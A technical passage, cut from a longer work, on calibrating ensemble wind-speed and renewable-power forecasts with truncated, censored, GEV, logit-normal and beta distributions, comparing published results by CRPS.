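The penalty therefore keeps the parameters from diverging, and it leaves ordinary fits unchanged because their coefficients are far too small to reach the threshold. But it still allows near-exponential forecasts. For example, the pair μ = −40 and σ = 10 incurs no penalty because the absolute values sum to exactly 50, yet raising μ by 1 m/s raises the forecast mean by only 0.047 m/s. A fit that would otherwise diverge may stop near the threshold, where the forecast mean is almost as unresponsive to changes in μ.

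The penalty also jumps at the threshold. When the total is just above 50, the penalty is already between 0.6 and 2.5, depending on how the total is divided among the four parameters. Slopes below the threshold don't reflect this jump, so a search that relies on them can't account for it in advance. Because the parameters have units, the same rule would also act differently if wind speeds were in knots.

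The penalty can hide the reason for an extreme fit. A faulty record should be removed, a window too short for the strong winds in it needs more days or similar stations, and a distribution whose upper tail is too light should be replaced with another. With the penalty, all three problems can produce finite coefficients that look like an ordinary fit. Kocsis and Baran report that quantile regression needed its fallback settings in about 0.03% of cases or fewer, but they don't report how often the penalty applied. Forecasters who use a penalty should record each station and day on which it applies and check the observations behind those fits.

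## Do other nonnegative distributions fit better?

Several distributions score slightly better than the truncated normal in most published tests. On the three ensembles used most in these comparisons, correcting with a truncated normal lowered the mean CRPS by 8–18%, and the best alternative lowered it by at most another 1.4%. The choice of distribution matters more for strong winds, where a light upper tail can make warnings too rare.

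### The alternatives and their defects

The table compares the truncated normal with five alternatives that researchers have used in EMOS models of wind speed. All six have a closed formula for the CRPS.

| Distribution | Parameters | Upper tail | Main defect for wind speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | 2 | Falls like exp(−x²/2σ²) | Light tail, and almost no skewness in strong wind |
| Truncated logistic | 2 | Exponential | Almost no skewness in strong wind |
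| Gamma | 2 | Exponential | Needs a positive mean, which a linear formula can violate |
| Log-normal | 2 | Heavier than exponential | Almost no probability near zero |
| Generalized extreme value (GEV) | 3 | A power of x if the shape is positive | Can give negative speeds a positive probability |
| Truncated GEV | 3 | As for the GEV | Harder to fit |

The log-normal distribution works poorly for light wind. The truncated normal forecast for the calm morning has a mean of 2.58 m/s and a standard deviation of 1.59 m/s, and gives an 8.1% chance of wind below 0.5 m/s. With the same mean and standard deviation, a gamma distribution gives 3.1% and a log-normal only 0.5%.

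The GEV has the distribution function

G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

wherever the square bracket is positive. The shape ξ controls the upper tail. If ξ is positive, the probability of exceeding x falls like x^(−1/ξ), which is slower than any exponential. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}, which has an exponential tail, and if ξ is negative there is an upper limit. Statisticians derived this family as the limiting distribution for the maximum of many independent values, so it is a natural candidate for the highest wind speed of the day. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir used it for German daily maxima and obtained a positive ξ in about 99.5% of their forecasts.

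The GEV formula allows negative speeds. With μ = σ = 2 m/s and ξ = 0, for example, their probability is G(0) = exp(−e), or 6.6%. *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model* (Baran, Szokol and Szabó, 2020) removes this probability by truncating the GEV at zero, which gives the distribution function [G(x) − G(0)]/[1 − G(0)]. For the paper's short-range forecasts, ξ had to stay between −0.278 and 1/3 during the search to guarantee a finite mean and positive skewness.

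Censoring the GEV at zero would be simpler and could only improve the CRPS, because moving the negative probability onto zero removes the part of the integral below zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir mention this option but consider it more suitable for rain than for wind.

### What a light upper tail costs

Suppose the wind speed forecast for a port has a mean of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 3 m/s. The probability of strong wind then depends on the distribution as follows.

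| Distribution | More than 15 m/s | More than 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | 4.8% | 0.04% |
| Truncated logistic | 4.6% | 0.24% |
| Gamma | 6.1% | 0.34% |
| Log-normal | 6.3% | 0.61% |
| GEV with ξ = 0 | 6.4% | 0.78% |

At 15 m/s the five probabilities are similar. At 20 m/s the log-normal probability is 14 times the truncated normal one.

If the port can secure its cranes for €2,000 and would otherwise suffer €1,000,000 of damage in a wind above 20 m/s, it should secure them whenever the probability of such a wind exceeds 0.2%. The truncated normal forecast gives a lower probability than that, so the port would do nothing. If the log-normal is correct, the expected damage is about €6,100, so relying on the truncated normal costs the port about €4,100 on average on each such day.

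This error has little effect on the ordinary CRPS. At any one threshold, a wrong probability raises the expected score by the square of the error, here (0.0061 − 0.0004)², or about 0.00003. An error of five percentage points near the middle of the distribution adds 0.0025, about 80 times as much. Minimizing the CRPS therefore does little to correct the tail, and comparing distributions by CRPS can easily miss a bad one.

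Scoring forecasts only on windy days rewards forecasters for exaggerating. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, using truncated normal forecasts for the United Kingdom. They multiplied the CRPS by a weight that increased with the observed wind speed and fitted the coefficients to this weighted score. On test cases above each station's 90th percentile, the resulting forecasts had a 26% better CRPS than those from an ordinary fit. But over all cases, they predicted such winds far too often, and their Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of exceeding that percentile and the outcome (1 or 0), was 18% worse.

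The usual solution is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which gives extra weight to high thresholds instead of high observations:

∫ [F(t) − 1{t ≥ y}]² dt, with the integral running from r to infinity.

Here r is the wind speed above which the forecaster cares about the probabilities. This score is proper. It is computed over every forecast case, so it also penalizes a forecast of strong wind on a day that stays calm.

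### Tests on three ensembles

Four studies published between 2013 and 2021 compared these distributions on overlapping data. Baran and Lerch's log-normal study used the University of Washington ensemble for 2008, ECMWF forecasts for 228 German stations from May 2010 to April 2011, and a Hungarian ensemble for ten cities in 2012–13. Their later mixture study and the truncated GEV study by Baran and colleagues used the same three data sets. The German data set came from Lerch and Thorarinsdottir. The forecasts were for one to two days ahead, and every fit pooled data from all stations over the previous 20 to 43 days.

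The table gives the mean CRPS in m/s for all winds and the threshold-weighted CRPS for strong winds. Each threshold is roughly the 95th percentile of the observed wind speeds. The last three rows are combinations of distributions.

| Forecast | Washington, all winds | Washington, above 10.5 m/s | Germany, all winds | Germany, above 12 m/s | Hungary, all winds | Hungary, above 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
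| Raw ensemble | 1.353 | 0.085 | 1.263 | 0.113 | 0.803 | 0.059 |
| Truncated normal | 1.114 | 0.074 | 1.045 | 0.110 | 0.738 | 0.054 |
| Log-normal | 1.114 | 0.073 | 1.037 | 0.109 | 0.741 | 0.054 |
| GEV | 1.100 | 0.072 | 1.034 | 0.106 | 0.737 | 0.052 |
| Truncated GEV | 1.099 | 0.072 | 1.031 | 0.106 | 0.736 | 0.052 |
| Truncated normal or log-normal | 1.105 | 0.073 | 1.033 | 0.103 | 0.737 | 0.054 |
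| Truncated normal or GEV | 1.105 | 0.072 | 1.033 | 0.103 | 0.735 | 0.052 |
| Weighted mixture of truncated normal and log-normal | 1.105 | 0.073 | 1.030 | 0.106 | 0.736 | 0.053 |

For all wind speeds together, the truncated normal achieves more than 90% of the best models' improvement over the raw ensemble in every data set. For strong winds, it achieves only about 30% in Germany, where it lowers the score from 0.113 to 0.110 and the best models lower it to 0.103, and roughly 70–85% in the other two data sets.

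The German forecasts also show that the truncated normal's tail is too light. An interval that should contain 96.1% of the observations contained 92.2% under the truncated normal and 94.8% under the GEV, though the GEV's interval was wider (8.2 m/s compared with 6.4 m/s). The GEV's heavier tail helped mainly at windy stations, and the models differed less in forecasts two and three days ahead. In Hungary, where the observations were ordinary wind speeds instead of maxima, the truncated normal did better than the log-normal on both CRPS and a test of the PIT histogram.

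The evidence against the truncated normal therefore comes largely from one year of German daily maxima. All four studies used that year, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The models in these tests also differ in more than their distributions. The GEV's scale depends on the ensemble mean, while the truncated normal's depends on the ensemble variance. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir used a statistical procedure to select the GEV's predictors, and the variance turned out to be almost no use. Some of the GEV's advantage may come from basing the scale on the ensemble mean, which a truncated normal model could also do.

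Pooling stations may also favour distributions with heavier tails. Suppose the forecast errors are normal at every station, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s at half of them and 3 m/s at the other half. The pooled errors have a standard deviation of 2.2 m/s, but errors more than three standard deviations above zero are nearly five times as common as under a normal distribution. A regional fit could then require a heavier tail even though a truncated normal fitted separately to each station would be adequate.

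### Tests on newer data

Baran and colleagues also ran a much larger test with separate fits for each station. It used ECMWF forecasts of daily maximum wind 1 to 15 days ahead for 1,059 stations in Europe and Asia from May 2014 to June 2018, with 100 days of training data. The GEV had the best CRPS, followed by the truncated GEV and the truncated normal, and the log-normal had the worst.

The ranking changed for strong winds. From day 4 onwards, the truncated normal had the best threshold-weighted score at 6, 7 and 9 m/s, the 90th, 95th and 98th percentiles of all the observations. One possible reason is that 100 days at one station contain too few strong winds to estimate a third parameter well. The thresholds were the same at every station, and 9 m/s is an ordinary daily maximum at an exposed coastal one, so the result is only weak evidence about storms.

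The GEV's probability of negative wind speeds became a serious problem in this larger test, where it averaged about 2.5% and was about 28% or more in one forecast out of a hundred. In the three older data sets, it averaged at most 0.33% and never exceeded 10%. Baran and colleagues therefore recommend the truncated GEV despite its slightly worse CRPS. In the older data sets, the truncated GEV had scored slightly better than the GEV, possibly because they fitted the truncated version by minimum CRPS and the GEV by maximum likelihood. In the larger test, they fitted both by minimum CRPS.

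The most recent comparison found no clear winner. Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, corrected 48-hour wind speed forecasts for more than 40 Dutch stations in the winters of 2015 to 2019. They started from a single model run instead of an ensemble and used one set of coefficients for all stations. With an ordinary CRPS fit and a linear model, they found that the log-normal and the GEV were both slightly better than the truncated normal between 1 and 12 m/s and worse above that, although they had expected both to be better for extremes.

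Hakvoort and colleagues suggest that their data may have favoured the truncated normal because they forecast ten-minute averages instead of maxima. Another possible reason is that they estimated the CRPS from random samples of each forecast, which contain few values from the tail. On the evidence so far, a heavier tail is most likely to help when forecasting daily maxima a day or two ahead, especially when the same coefficients are used for many different stations.

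### Switching between distributions

A regime-switching model uses the truncated normal when the ensemble median is below a threshold and a heavier-tailed distribution when it is above. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir chose a threshold of 7.5 m/s by comparing CRPS values over three earlier months, and their model then used the GEV for about 18% of the forecasts. Baran and Lerch used the log-normal as the second distribution and chose thresholds of 5.7 m/s for the Washington ensemble, 8.0 m/s for Germany and 6.9 m/s for Hungary. Their model then used the log-normal for about a third, 14% and 4% of the forecasts, respectively.

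Both switching models had the best strong-wind score in Germany, 0.103, compared with 0.106 for the GEV alone and 0.109 for the log-normal alone. The heavier tail probably doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the GEV and log-normal models use it for every forecast and still scored worse. The switching models have the further advantage of fitting separate coefficients to the cases on each side of the threshold, which lets the relation between forecast and observed wind differ between ordinary and windy days.

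The Hungarian data give some support to this explanation. With only ten cities, Baran and Lerch had too few cases to split, so they fitted both distributions to all the data. Their switching models did no better in strong wind than the heavier-tailed distributions alone. A model with truncated normals on both sides of the threshold would separate the two effects, but none of these studies reports one.

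### Mixtures and Bayesian model averaging

A weighted mixture avoids the threshold by using both distributions in every forecast. Its density is

ωg(x) + (1 − ω)h(x),

where g is a truncated normal density, h is a log-normal density and the weight ω lies between 0 and 1. With exchangeable members, each part has four coefficients, so the fit has to estimate nine. For the port, a mixture with equal weights would give a 0.33% chance of more than 20 m/s, almost all of it from the log-normal part.

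In Germany the mixture had the lowest CRPS of all the models, but the switching model was better in strong wind. The mixture's clearest advantage was calibration. When fitted by minimum CRPS, it failed the test for a flat PIT histogram in 68% of the German samples, while the truncated normal, the log-normal and the switching model failed it in all of them.

Baran and Lerch report that the mixture had a better CRPS than the truncated normal in Germany and that the difference was highly significant, with a test statistic of −45. That statistic probably overstates the evidence, because for one-day forecasts their test treats successive score differences as uncorrelated, even though neighbouring stations experience the same storms. The difference in CRPS was also small, at 0.015 m/s.

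In *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting using Bayesian model averaging with truncated normal components*, Baran had already built a mixture in another way, with one truncated normal for each ensemble member. The density is

w₁g₁(x) + … + w_Mg_M(x),

where the k-th component has location β₀ₖ + β₁ₖfₖ and all components share the same scale σ. The weights add up to one and reflect how well each member performed in the training period. Exchangeable members share the same weight and the same coefficients.

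Unlike EMOS, this approach has no separate coefficient for the influence of the ensemble spread. For equally weighted members of 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s, the variance of the mixture before truncation is σ² + β₁² × 1.25, where 1.25 is the ensemble variance. Because β₁ also corrects the bias, reducing the influence of an uninformative spread also changes the locations of the components. However, a mixture can have two peaks, which is useful if half the members predict that a front will arrive by noon and the other half do not, whereas a single truncated normal has to cover both possibilities with one broad peak.

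*Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods* (Baran, Horányi and Nemoda, 2013) compares the two methods on the Hungarian forecasts of temperature and wind speed for 2012–13. For wind speed, it tests Bayesian model averaging (BMA) with both gamma and truncated normal components. Overall, the best version of BMA was slightly more accurate than EMOS. Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting had found very similar performance between gamma mixtures and their truncated normal model. EMOS usually has fewer coefficients and needs less computing, so such a small gain is a weak reason to switch to BMA.

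### Fitting with more weight on strong winds

Forecasters can also keep the truncated normal and choose its coefficients by minimizing the threshold-weighted CRPS. For a threshold r, this score equals the ordinary CRPS computed after moving all forecast probability below r, and any observation below r, up to r. The fit therefore ignores how the forecast distributes its probability below r and uses its few coefficients to fit the distribution above r.

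Wessel and colleagues tested this on 48-hour forecasts from the Met Office's 18-member global ensemble at 124 British stations. They divided the stations into four clusters, fitted the models to data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months. When they set the threshold at each station's 90th percentile, the threshold-weighted score improved by 1.3% on average and by up to 2.5%, but the ordinary CRPS of the truncated normal forecasts worsened by 3.6%. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, the threshold-weighted score improved by 0.8% on average and the CRPS worsened by less.

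The loss shows that the model is wrong somewhere. Both scores are proper, so with a correct model and enough data, both fits would give nearly the same coefficients and there would be no trade-off. The CRPS still became 2.9% worse with a truncated logistic distribution, which has a heavier tail.

Wessel and colleagues propose two compromises. One minimizes the sum

CRPS + γ × threshold-weighted CRPS,

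where a larger γ puts more emphasis on strong wind. With γ = 20, the truncated normal kept nearly all of its gain in strong wind, and the loss in ordinary CRPS fell from 3.6% to 1.6%. The other compromise fits the model once with each score and averages the two forecast distributions. A weight of 0.6 on the ordinary forecast kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. Averaging has the practical advantage that forecasters can change the balance later without fitting the models again.

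In the Dutch test, the trade-off was much more severe for linear models. Hakvoort and colleagues fitted a truncated normal with a threshold of 12 m/s and obtained better probabilities for winds above 15 m/s, but at lower thresholds the Brier score was up to about 50% worse than with an ordinary fit. A weight that rose gradually with wind speed reduced both the gain and the loss. For their best neural networks, a weight that less than doubled from calm to storm improved the forecasts above 12 m/s with no noticeable loss below.

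Weighted fitting also needs more data than an ordinary fit, because few observations exceed the threshold. Wessel and colleagues found little benefit when they fitted each station separately, even with 21 months of data, and a threshold at the 90th percentile required more stations than one at the 80th. The gains shrank near the 99th percentile. A forecaster fitting to a 60-day window at one station would probably lose accuracy in ordinary wind without gaining any in storms.

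## Does it suit wind power, solar power and other quantities with an upper limit?

The truncated normal works reasonably well for the combined wind power of a large region, because the total rarely comes close to zero or to its maximum. It is much less suitable for a single turbine or solar plant, whose output is often exactly zero and sometimes at its maximum. Those cases need a distribution with both a lower and an upper limit, usually with some probability on the limits themselves.

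### From wind to power

A turbine's power curve gives its output at each wind speed. Pinson (2010), in *On probabilistic forecasting of wind power time-series*, describes the typical shape. The turbine produces nothing below a cut-in speed of about 3–4 m/s. Output then rises steeply until it reaches the turbine's capacity at a rated speed of about 14–18 m/s. It stays level at higher speeds, but in a storm the turbine shuts down to avoid damage.

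The table uses a simplified turbine with a cut-in speed of 3 m/s and a rated speed of 14 m/s. Between these speeds, its output increases with the cube of the wind speed.

| Wind speed (m/s) | Output (% of capacity) | Extra output from 1 m/s more wind (% of capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 26 | 10 |
| 12 | 63 | 17 |
| 17 | 100 | 0 |

The same error in the wind forecast can therefore cause no error in the power forecast or a very large one. Because of the curve, the power at the average wind speed also differs from the average power. If one ensemble member predicts 8 m/s and another 12 m/s, their outputs are 18% and 63% of capacity, which average 40%. The output at their average wind speed of 10 m/s is only 36%.

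Converting a smooth forecast of wind speed to power concentrates some of the probability at exactly zero and exactly full output. For the calm morning in the earlier sections, with a location and scale of 2 m/s, the truncated normal gives a 63% chance of wind below 3 m/s, and therefore of no output. With a location of 12 m/s and a scale of 3 m/s, it gives a 25% chance of full output.

### Two mismatches

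A truncated normal forecast of power cannot reproduce the concentrations of probability at zero output and at full capacity. It gives no probability to an output of exactly zero, and it has no upper limit. If we measure output as a share of capacity, a forecast with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.2 gives a 16% probability to outputs above 1, which are impossible.

As with negative wind speeds, the CRPS hardly penalizes the impossible values, which add only 0.0014 (0.14% of capacity) to this forecast's score. They matter more to someone who needs to know the probability of full output or of an overloaded power line.

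A simple partial fix is to move all the probability above capacity onto capacity itself after fitting. This can only improve the CRPS, just as censoring the GEV at zero does. The fix cannot be used at zero, because truncation has already spread the probability from below zero over the positive values.

### Should we correct the weather, the power or both?

An ensemble power forecast has two stages, forecasting the weather and converting that forecast to power, and a correction can come after either. In 2022, Phipps and colleagues compared the four possible strategies: correcting nothing, only the weather, only the power, or both.

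The tests covered two simulated wind farms and two real regions. The simulated farms imitate a 130 MW onshore farm in Germany and a 400 MW German farm in the North Sea. The regions are bidding zones 3 and 4 of the Swedish electricity market, which cover the south of the country and contain most of its wind power. The test periods were January to August 2018 for the farms and January 2018 to August 2019 for the zones. Forecasts extended up to 24 hours ahead.

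To convert weather into power, they fitted a linear regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. The inputs included wind speed, temperature, surface pressure and the power output 24 hours earlier. They fitted both models to past weather as reconstructed from observations, not to past forecasts. They then ran each of the 51 ECMWF ensemble members through the model to obtain 51 power forecasts.

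For the weather correction, they fitted EMOS to each variable, with a truncated normal for wind speed and a normal distribution for temperature and the two wind components. They drew 51 values from each corrected distribution and ran them through the power model. For the power correction, they fitted a truncated normal to the 51 power forecasts, using the most recent 40 days. The table gives the mean CRPS in megawatts for forecasts 24 hours ahead.

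| Data and power model | Nothing corrected | Weather only | Power only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm on land, linear regression | 6.08 | 5.90 | 5.76 | 5.77 |
| Farm on land, random forest | 5.84 | 5.83 | 5.38 | 5.70 |
| Farm at sea, linear regression | 24.1 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| Farm at sea, random forest | 25.5 | 24.9 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
| Zone 3, linear regression | 93.3 | 99.0 | 68.0 | 65.8 |
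| Zone 3, random forest | 88.1 | 91.2 | 58.9 | 57.2 |
| Zone 4, linear regression | 51.2 | 48.9 | 43.7 | 43.1 |
| Zone 4, random forest | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 37.3 |

Correcting the power improved the forecast in every row. In zone 3 with linear regression, it improved the CRPS by 27%, and correcting the weather as well raised that to 29%. Over all eight lead times in that zone, also correcting the weather added only about 1%. Phipps and colleagues therefore recommend correcting the power alone, which requires one fit rather than one for each weather variable plus one for the power.

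Correcting only the weather forecasts made the zone 3 power forecasts worse at every lead time, with both power models. With linear regression, the mean CRPS rose by about 10%. In zone 4 the effect was mixed, and at the simulated farms the power forecasts mostly improved slightly.

Studies that correct only the wind forecast cannot show how much the correction would improve a power forecast. Baran and Baran, for example, scored their corrected forecasts for the Hungarian wind farms on wind speed, not power.

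### Why correcting the weather can fail

Converting weather to power introduces errors that a weather correction cannot remove. Suppose that uncertainty about the weather contributes a standard deviation of 80 MW to the power forecast, and that the conversion adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 60 MW. The total error then has a standard deviation of 100 MW, but a perfectly calibrated weather ensemble would produce power forecasts with a spread of only 80 MW.

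In the histograms of 12-hour forecasts for the onshore wind farm, each weather variable was almost perfectly calibrated after correction, but the power ensemble was still underdispersed. It became calibrated only when Phipps and colleagues corrected the power ensemble itself.

This explains why a weather correction may not help. One possible reason it would do harm is that two errors had been cancelling. If the weather model predicts too much wind and the power model turns wind into too little power, correcting only the wind leaves the power forecast too low. Such an error in the power model is plausible for the Swedish data. Phipps and colleagues fitted the power models to 2015–2017 and tested them on later output in megawatts, which depends on new turbines and outages as well as on the wind. As capacity grows, an old power model will tend to predict too little. A correction fitted to the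 last 40 days of power can adjust for this, but a weather correction cannot. This might also explain why the power correction helped much more in zone 3 than at the simulated farms, whose capacity was fixed, but the study did not test this explanation.

The weather correction also treated the variables as independent, so it could combine a strong wind speed with wind components that imply a light wind. Phipps and colleagues did not consider this important, because restoring the links between variables had made no noticeable difference in their earlier work.

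A test on solar power led to the same conclusion. Horat, Klerings and Lerch (2024), in *Improving Model Chain Approaches for Probabilistic Solar Energy Forecasting*, applied the four strategies to a plant in southern California with simulated output of up to 20 MW. They used a chain of physical formulas to convert forecasts of solar irradiance, the sunlight reaching a horizontal surface, into power. They used a normal distribution censored at zero and at 20 MW. The table gives the mean CRPS for 2020 in megawatts.

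| What they corrected | One set of coefficients for the whole day | Separate coefficients for each hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| Irradiance only | 0.676 | 0.651 |
| Power only | 0.564 | 0.305 |
| Both | 0.573 | 0.306 |

With separate coefficients for each hour, the irradiance correction improved the CRPS of the irradiance forecasts by 25%. But the power forecasts were still too high in the morning and too low in the afternoon, mostly because of errors in converting irradiance to power. Removing these errors required correcting the power forecasts themselves, with coefficients that could differ between hours.

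### How much did the wind test reveal about the limits?

The truncated normal did well in the 2022 test, but this is little evidence of how it behaves at zero, because none of the four data sets contained an output of exactly zero.

| Data | Minimum (MW) | Median (MW) | Upper quartile (MW) | Maximum (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm on land (130 MW) | 0.13 | 23.5 | 40.0 | 128.8 |
| Farm at sea (400 MW) | 1.2 | 236.8 | 333.2 | 385.6 |
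| Zone 3 | 3 | 568 | 967 | 2,246 |
| Zone 4 | 2 | 352 | 664 | 1,463 |

In zone 3, the truncated normal was probably almost identical to an ordinary normal distribution most of the time. The expected CRPS of a calibrated normal forecast is 0.56 times its standard deviation, so a CRPS of 68 MW corresponds to a standard deviation of about 120 MW. Output was above 278 MW, more than two standard deviations above zero, three quarters of the time.

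The upper limit matters most for the offshore farm, which produced more than 83% of its capacity a quarter of the time. By the same calculation, its typical scale was about 42 MW. A forecast with that scale and a location at the upper quartile would put about 5% of its probability above the 400 MW limit. Phipps and colleagues did not try a distribution with an upper limit, so their test does not measure how much accuracy was lost by ignoring it.

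They also tried the gamma distribution, which has no upper limit either. They describe its results as almost identical to the truncated normal's, and neither distribution was clearly better over the whole study. The differences were larger in some individual cases. With linear regression in zone 4, the truncated normal's CRPS after correcting only the power was 6% better on average over the eight lead times. With the random forest at the farm on land, the gamma was 5% better.

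### Truncating or censoring at both ends

The simplest remedy is to keep the normal distribution and give it a second limit. Let output run from 0 to 1, where 1 is full capacity. A doubly truncated normal has the density

g(x) = φ((x − μ)/σ) / (σ[Φ((1 − μ)/σ) − Φ(−μ/σ)]) for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1,

and zero elsewhere.

A doubly censored normal instead moves the probability outside the limits onto them:

- the probability of no output is Φ(−μ/σ)
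- the probability of full output is 1 − Φ((1 − μ)/σ)
- between the limits, the distribution function is Φ((x − μ)/σ), as for an ordinary normal.

The table compares them for μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.2.

| | Truncated at zero only | Truncated at both ends | Censored at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of more than capacity | 15.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of exactly full output | 0 | 0 | 15.9% |
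| Probability of more than 90% of capacity | 30.9% | 17.8% | 30.9% |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Double truncation nearly halves the probability of an output above 90% of capacity, because it spreads the probability above capacity over the whole range. Turbine output in strong wind collects at capacity, so censoring, which puts that excess probability at the limit, is usually the better choice. Double truncation is more suitable when the quantity has two limits but rarely reaches either.

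Censoring requires no extra coefficients, and its CRPS is easy to compute. Outside the limits, the censored forecast agrees exactly with the observation's step function, so its CRPS is that of the ordinary normal minus the two tails:

CRPS(censored) = CRPS(normal) − σ[T(μ/σ) + T((1 − μ)/σ)],

where T(s) is the integral of Q(t)² from s to infinity, and Q is the upper-tail probability of the standard normal distribution. The method that gave the closed formula for the truncated normal also gives

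T(s) = 2φ(s)Q(s) − sQ(s)² − Q(√2 s)/√π.

The subtracted amount depends on μ and σ but not on the observation. Fitting an ordinary normal distribution and censoring it afterwards can therefore give different coefficients from fitting the censored distribution directly.

The location of a censored forecast can lie outside the limits. If μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.2, as fractions of capacity, the forecast gives an 84% chance of full output. EMOS's linear link functions therefore still work on very windy days, when the fitted location may exceed capacity.

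### Logit transformations

Another approach stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line and uses a normal distribution there. Pinson (2012), in *Very short-term probabilistic forecasting of wind power with generalized logit-Normal distributions*, does this with the transformation

y = ln[x^ν/(1 − x^ν)],

where x is the output and ν is a positive number. With ν = 1 this is the ordinary logit, the logarithm of x/(1 − x). Other values let the transformation treat the two limits differently, which is useful because the power curve does not bend in the same way at both ends. If y is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the density of the output is

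f(x) = ν/(σ√(2π) x(1 − x^ν)) × exp{−½[(y − μ)/σ]²} for 0 < x < 1,

as Pierrot and Pinson (2020), in *Adaptive Generalized Logit-Normal Distributions for Wind Power Short-Term Forecasting*, give it.

This automatically narrows the forecast near the limits. With ν = 1 and σ = 1, a forecast with a median of 0.50 has a central 90% interval from 0.16 to 0.84. If the median is 0.95, the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. A doubly censored normal narrows near the limits only because its tails are cut off, unless the formula for σ also reduces the spread there.

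The logit of 0 or 1 is infinite, so the transformation cannot handle an output exactly at a limit. In the 2010 report, Pinson therefore censors the transformed values at the logits of ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.001, the resolution of the power measurements. The probability of no output is then the normal probability below the lower censoring point, and the probability of full output is the normal probability above the upper one. The two parameters μ and σ still determine the whole forecast.

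Pinson tested the method on forecasts 10 minutes ahead for Horns Rev, a 160 MW wind farm off the Danish coast, using data from 2005–06, and found that it performed better than normal and beta distributions. The best ν was 3.2, well above the value of 1 that gives the ordinary logit.

Pierrot and Pinson repeated the test at Anholt, another Danish offshore farm, with data from April to August 2014. They estimated ν together with the other parameters and compared fixed coefficients with coefficients updated after every observation.

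| Forecast 10 minutes ahead | Mean CRPS (% of capacity) |
|---|---|
| Last output, with the spread of recent errors | 1.36 |
| Normal, fixed coefficients | 1.28 |
| Normal, updated coefficients | 1.23 |
| Generalized logit-normal, fixed coefficients | 1.21 |
| Generalized logit-normal, updated coefficients | 1.06 |

With updated coefficients, the logit-normal's CRPS was 14% better than the normal's, and its advantage was greatest near the limits. The root mean square error of the single-number forecasts improved by less than 1%, so the transformation mainly improved the description of uncertainty.

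These forecasts use only recent power output, because weather forecasts add little so few minutes ahead. The results may not apply to forecasts for the next day, where the location and scale would have to come from an ensemble. In the Swedish data of Phipps and colleagues, weather forecasts quickly became important as the lead time grew. In zone 3, linear regression without any weather forecast had a CRPS of 68 MW three hours ahead, compared with 58 MW for the uncorrected ensemble. At 24 hours the figures were 274 and 93 MW.

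The method also assumes that the upper limit is known. Pierrot and Pinson point out that it can change, such as when a grid operator orders a wind farm to reduce its output. *Forecasting offshore wind energy*, a later work on the logit-normal distribution presented in 2024, deals with varying limits.

### Turning power back into wind

In *Improved Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts with an Inverse Power Curve Transformation*, Messner, Zeileis and colleagues (2013) use the manufacturer's power curve instead of a general transformation. They also published the method as a journal article in 2014.

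1. Convert each past power output into a wind speed by reading the power curve backwards. An output of zero becomes the cut-in speed v_c, and full output becomes the rated speed v_r.

2. Fit a normal distribution to these wind speeds, with a location and scale that depend on the weather forecast. Treat the values at v_c and v_r as censored, because the real wind may have been weaker than v_c or stronger than v_r.

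3. Convert the quantiles of the new wind forecast back into power with the same curve. Any quantile below v_c becomes zero output, and any quantile above v_r becomes full output.

The fit uses maximum likelihood. An observation between the limits contributes the normal density φ((v − μ)/σ)/σ. An observation of zero output contributes the probability Φ((v_c − μ)/σ), and one of full output contributes 1 − Φ((v_r − μ)/σ).

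The method needs no truncation at zero. A turbine produces the same output at every wind speed below the cut-in speed, so it does not matter if the normal distribution assigns some probability to speeds below 0 m/s.

Converting power to wind speed makes the relation between forecast and observation almost a straight line with nearly constant scatter, so a simple model is enough. One could instead run the wind forecast through the power curve and fit a regression to power, but the steep part of the curve magnifies errors in the wind forecast and the flat parts shrink them, so the size of the error varies greatly with the forecast.

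Messner and colleagues tested this with 2006 to 2009 data from a 2 MW turbine in eastern Austria, with about 1,340 cases for each of four lead times between 12 and 48 hours. They counted a p-value below 0.05 as a calibration failure. Their best censored normal model had median p-values between 0.07 and 0.23. The models fitted directly to power had values between 0.00 and 0.09 and failed at several lead times.

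Those models used a different scale and also ignored censoring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inverse power curve. Censoring did improve the results for quantile regression on the converted wind speeds, raising the median p-values from 0.04–0.07 to 0.10–0.19.

The gain in practical value was much less clear. In a simple model of an electricity market, the differences between the methods were small and mostly not significant. The censored normal had an advantage with limited data, and the version that used the ensemble spread was already the best with 100 training cases.

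The turbine was at a site with fairly light wind. It rarely reached full output and never shut down in a storm, so the trial mostly tested the method at the lower limit. Storm shutdowns would be a problem for the method, because zero output could then mean either too little wind or too much. A wind farm with several types of turbine has no single manufacturer's curve, so Messner and colleagues suggest estimating one from past data.

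### Beta distributions with probability at the limits

The beta distribution is the standard two-parameter distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

x^(p−1)(1 − x)^(q−1),

with p and q positive. It can be symmetric, skewed in either direction or highest at both ends. With a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, p is 2.4 and q is 0.6. The density then rises without limit towards full capacity, and the chance of an output above 90% is 43%.

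A beta still gives no probability to exactly 0 or 1, so we have to add it. If w₀ is the probability of no output and w₁ the probability of full output, the distribution function is

F(x) = w₀ + (1 − w₀ − w₁)B(x) for 0 ≤ x < 1,

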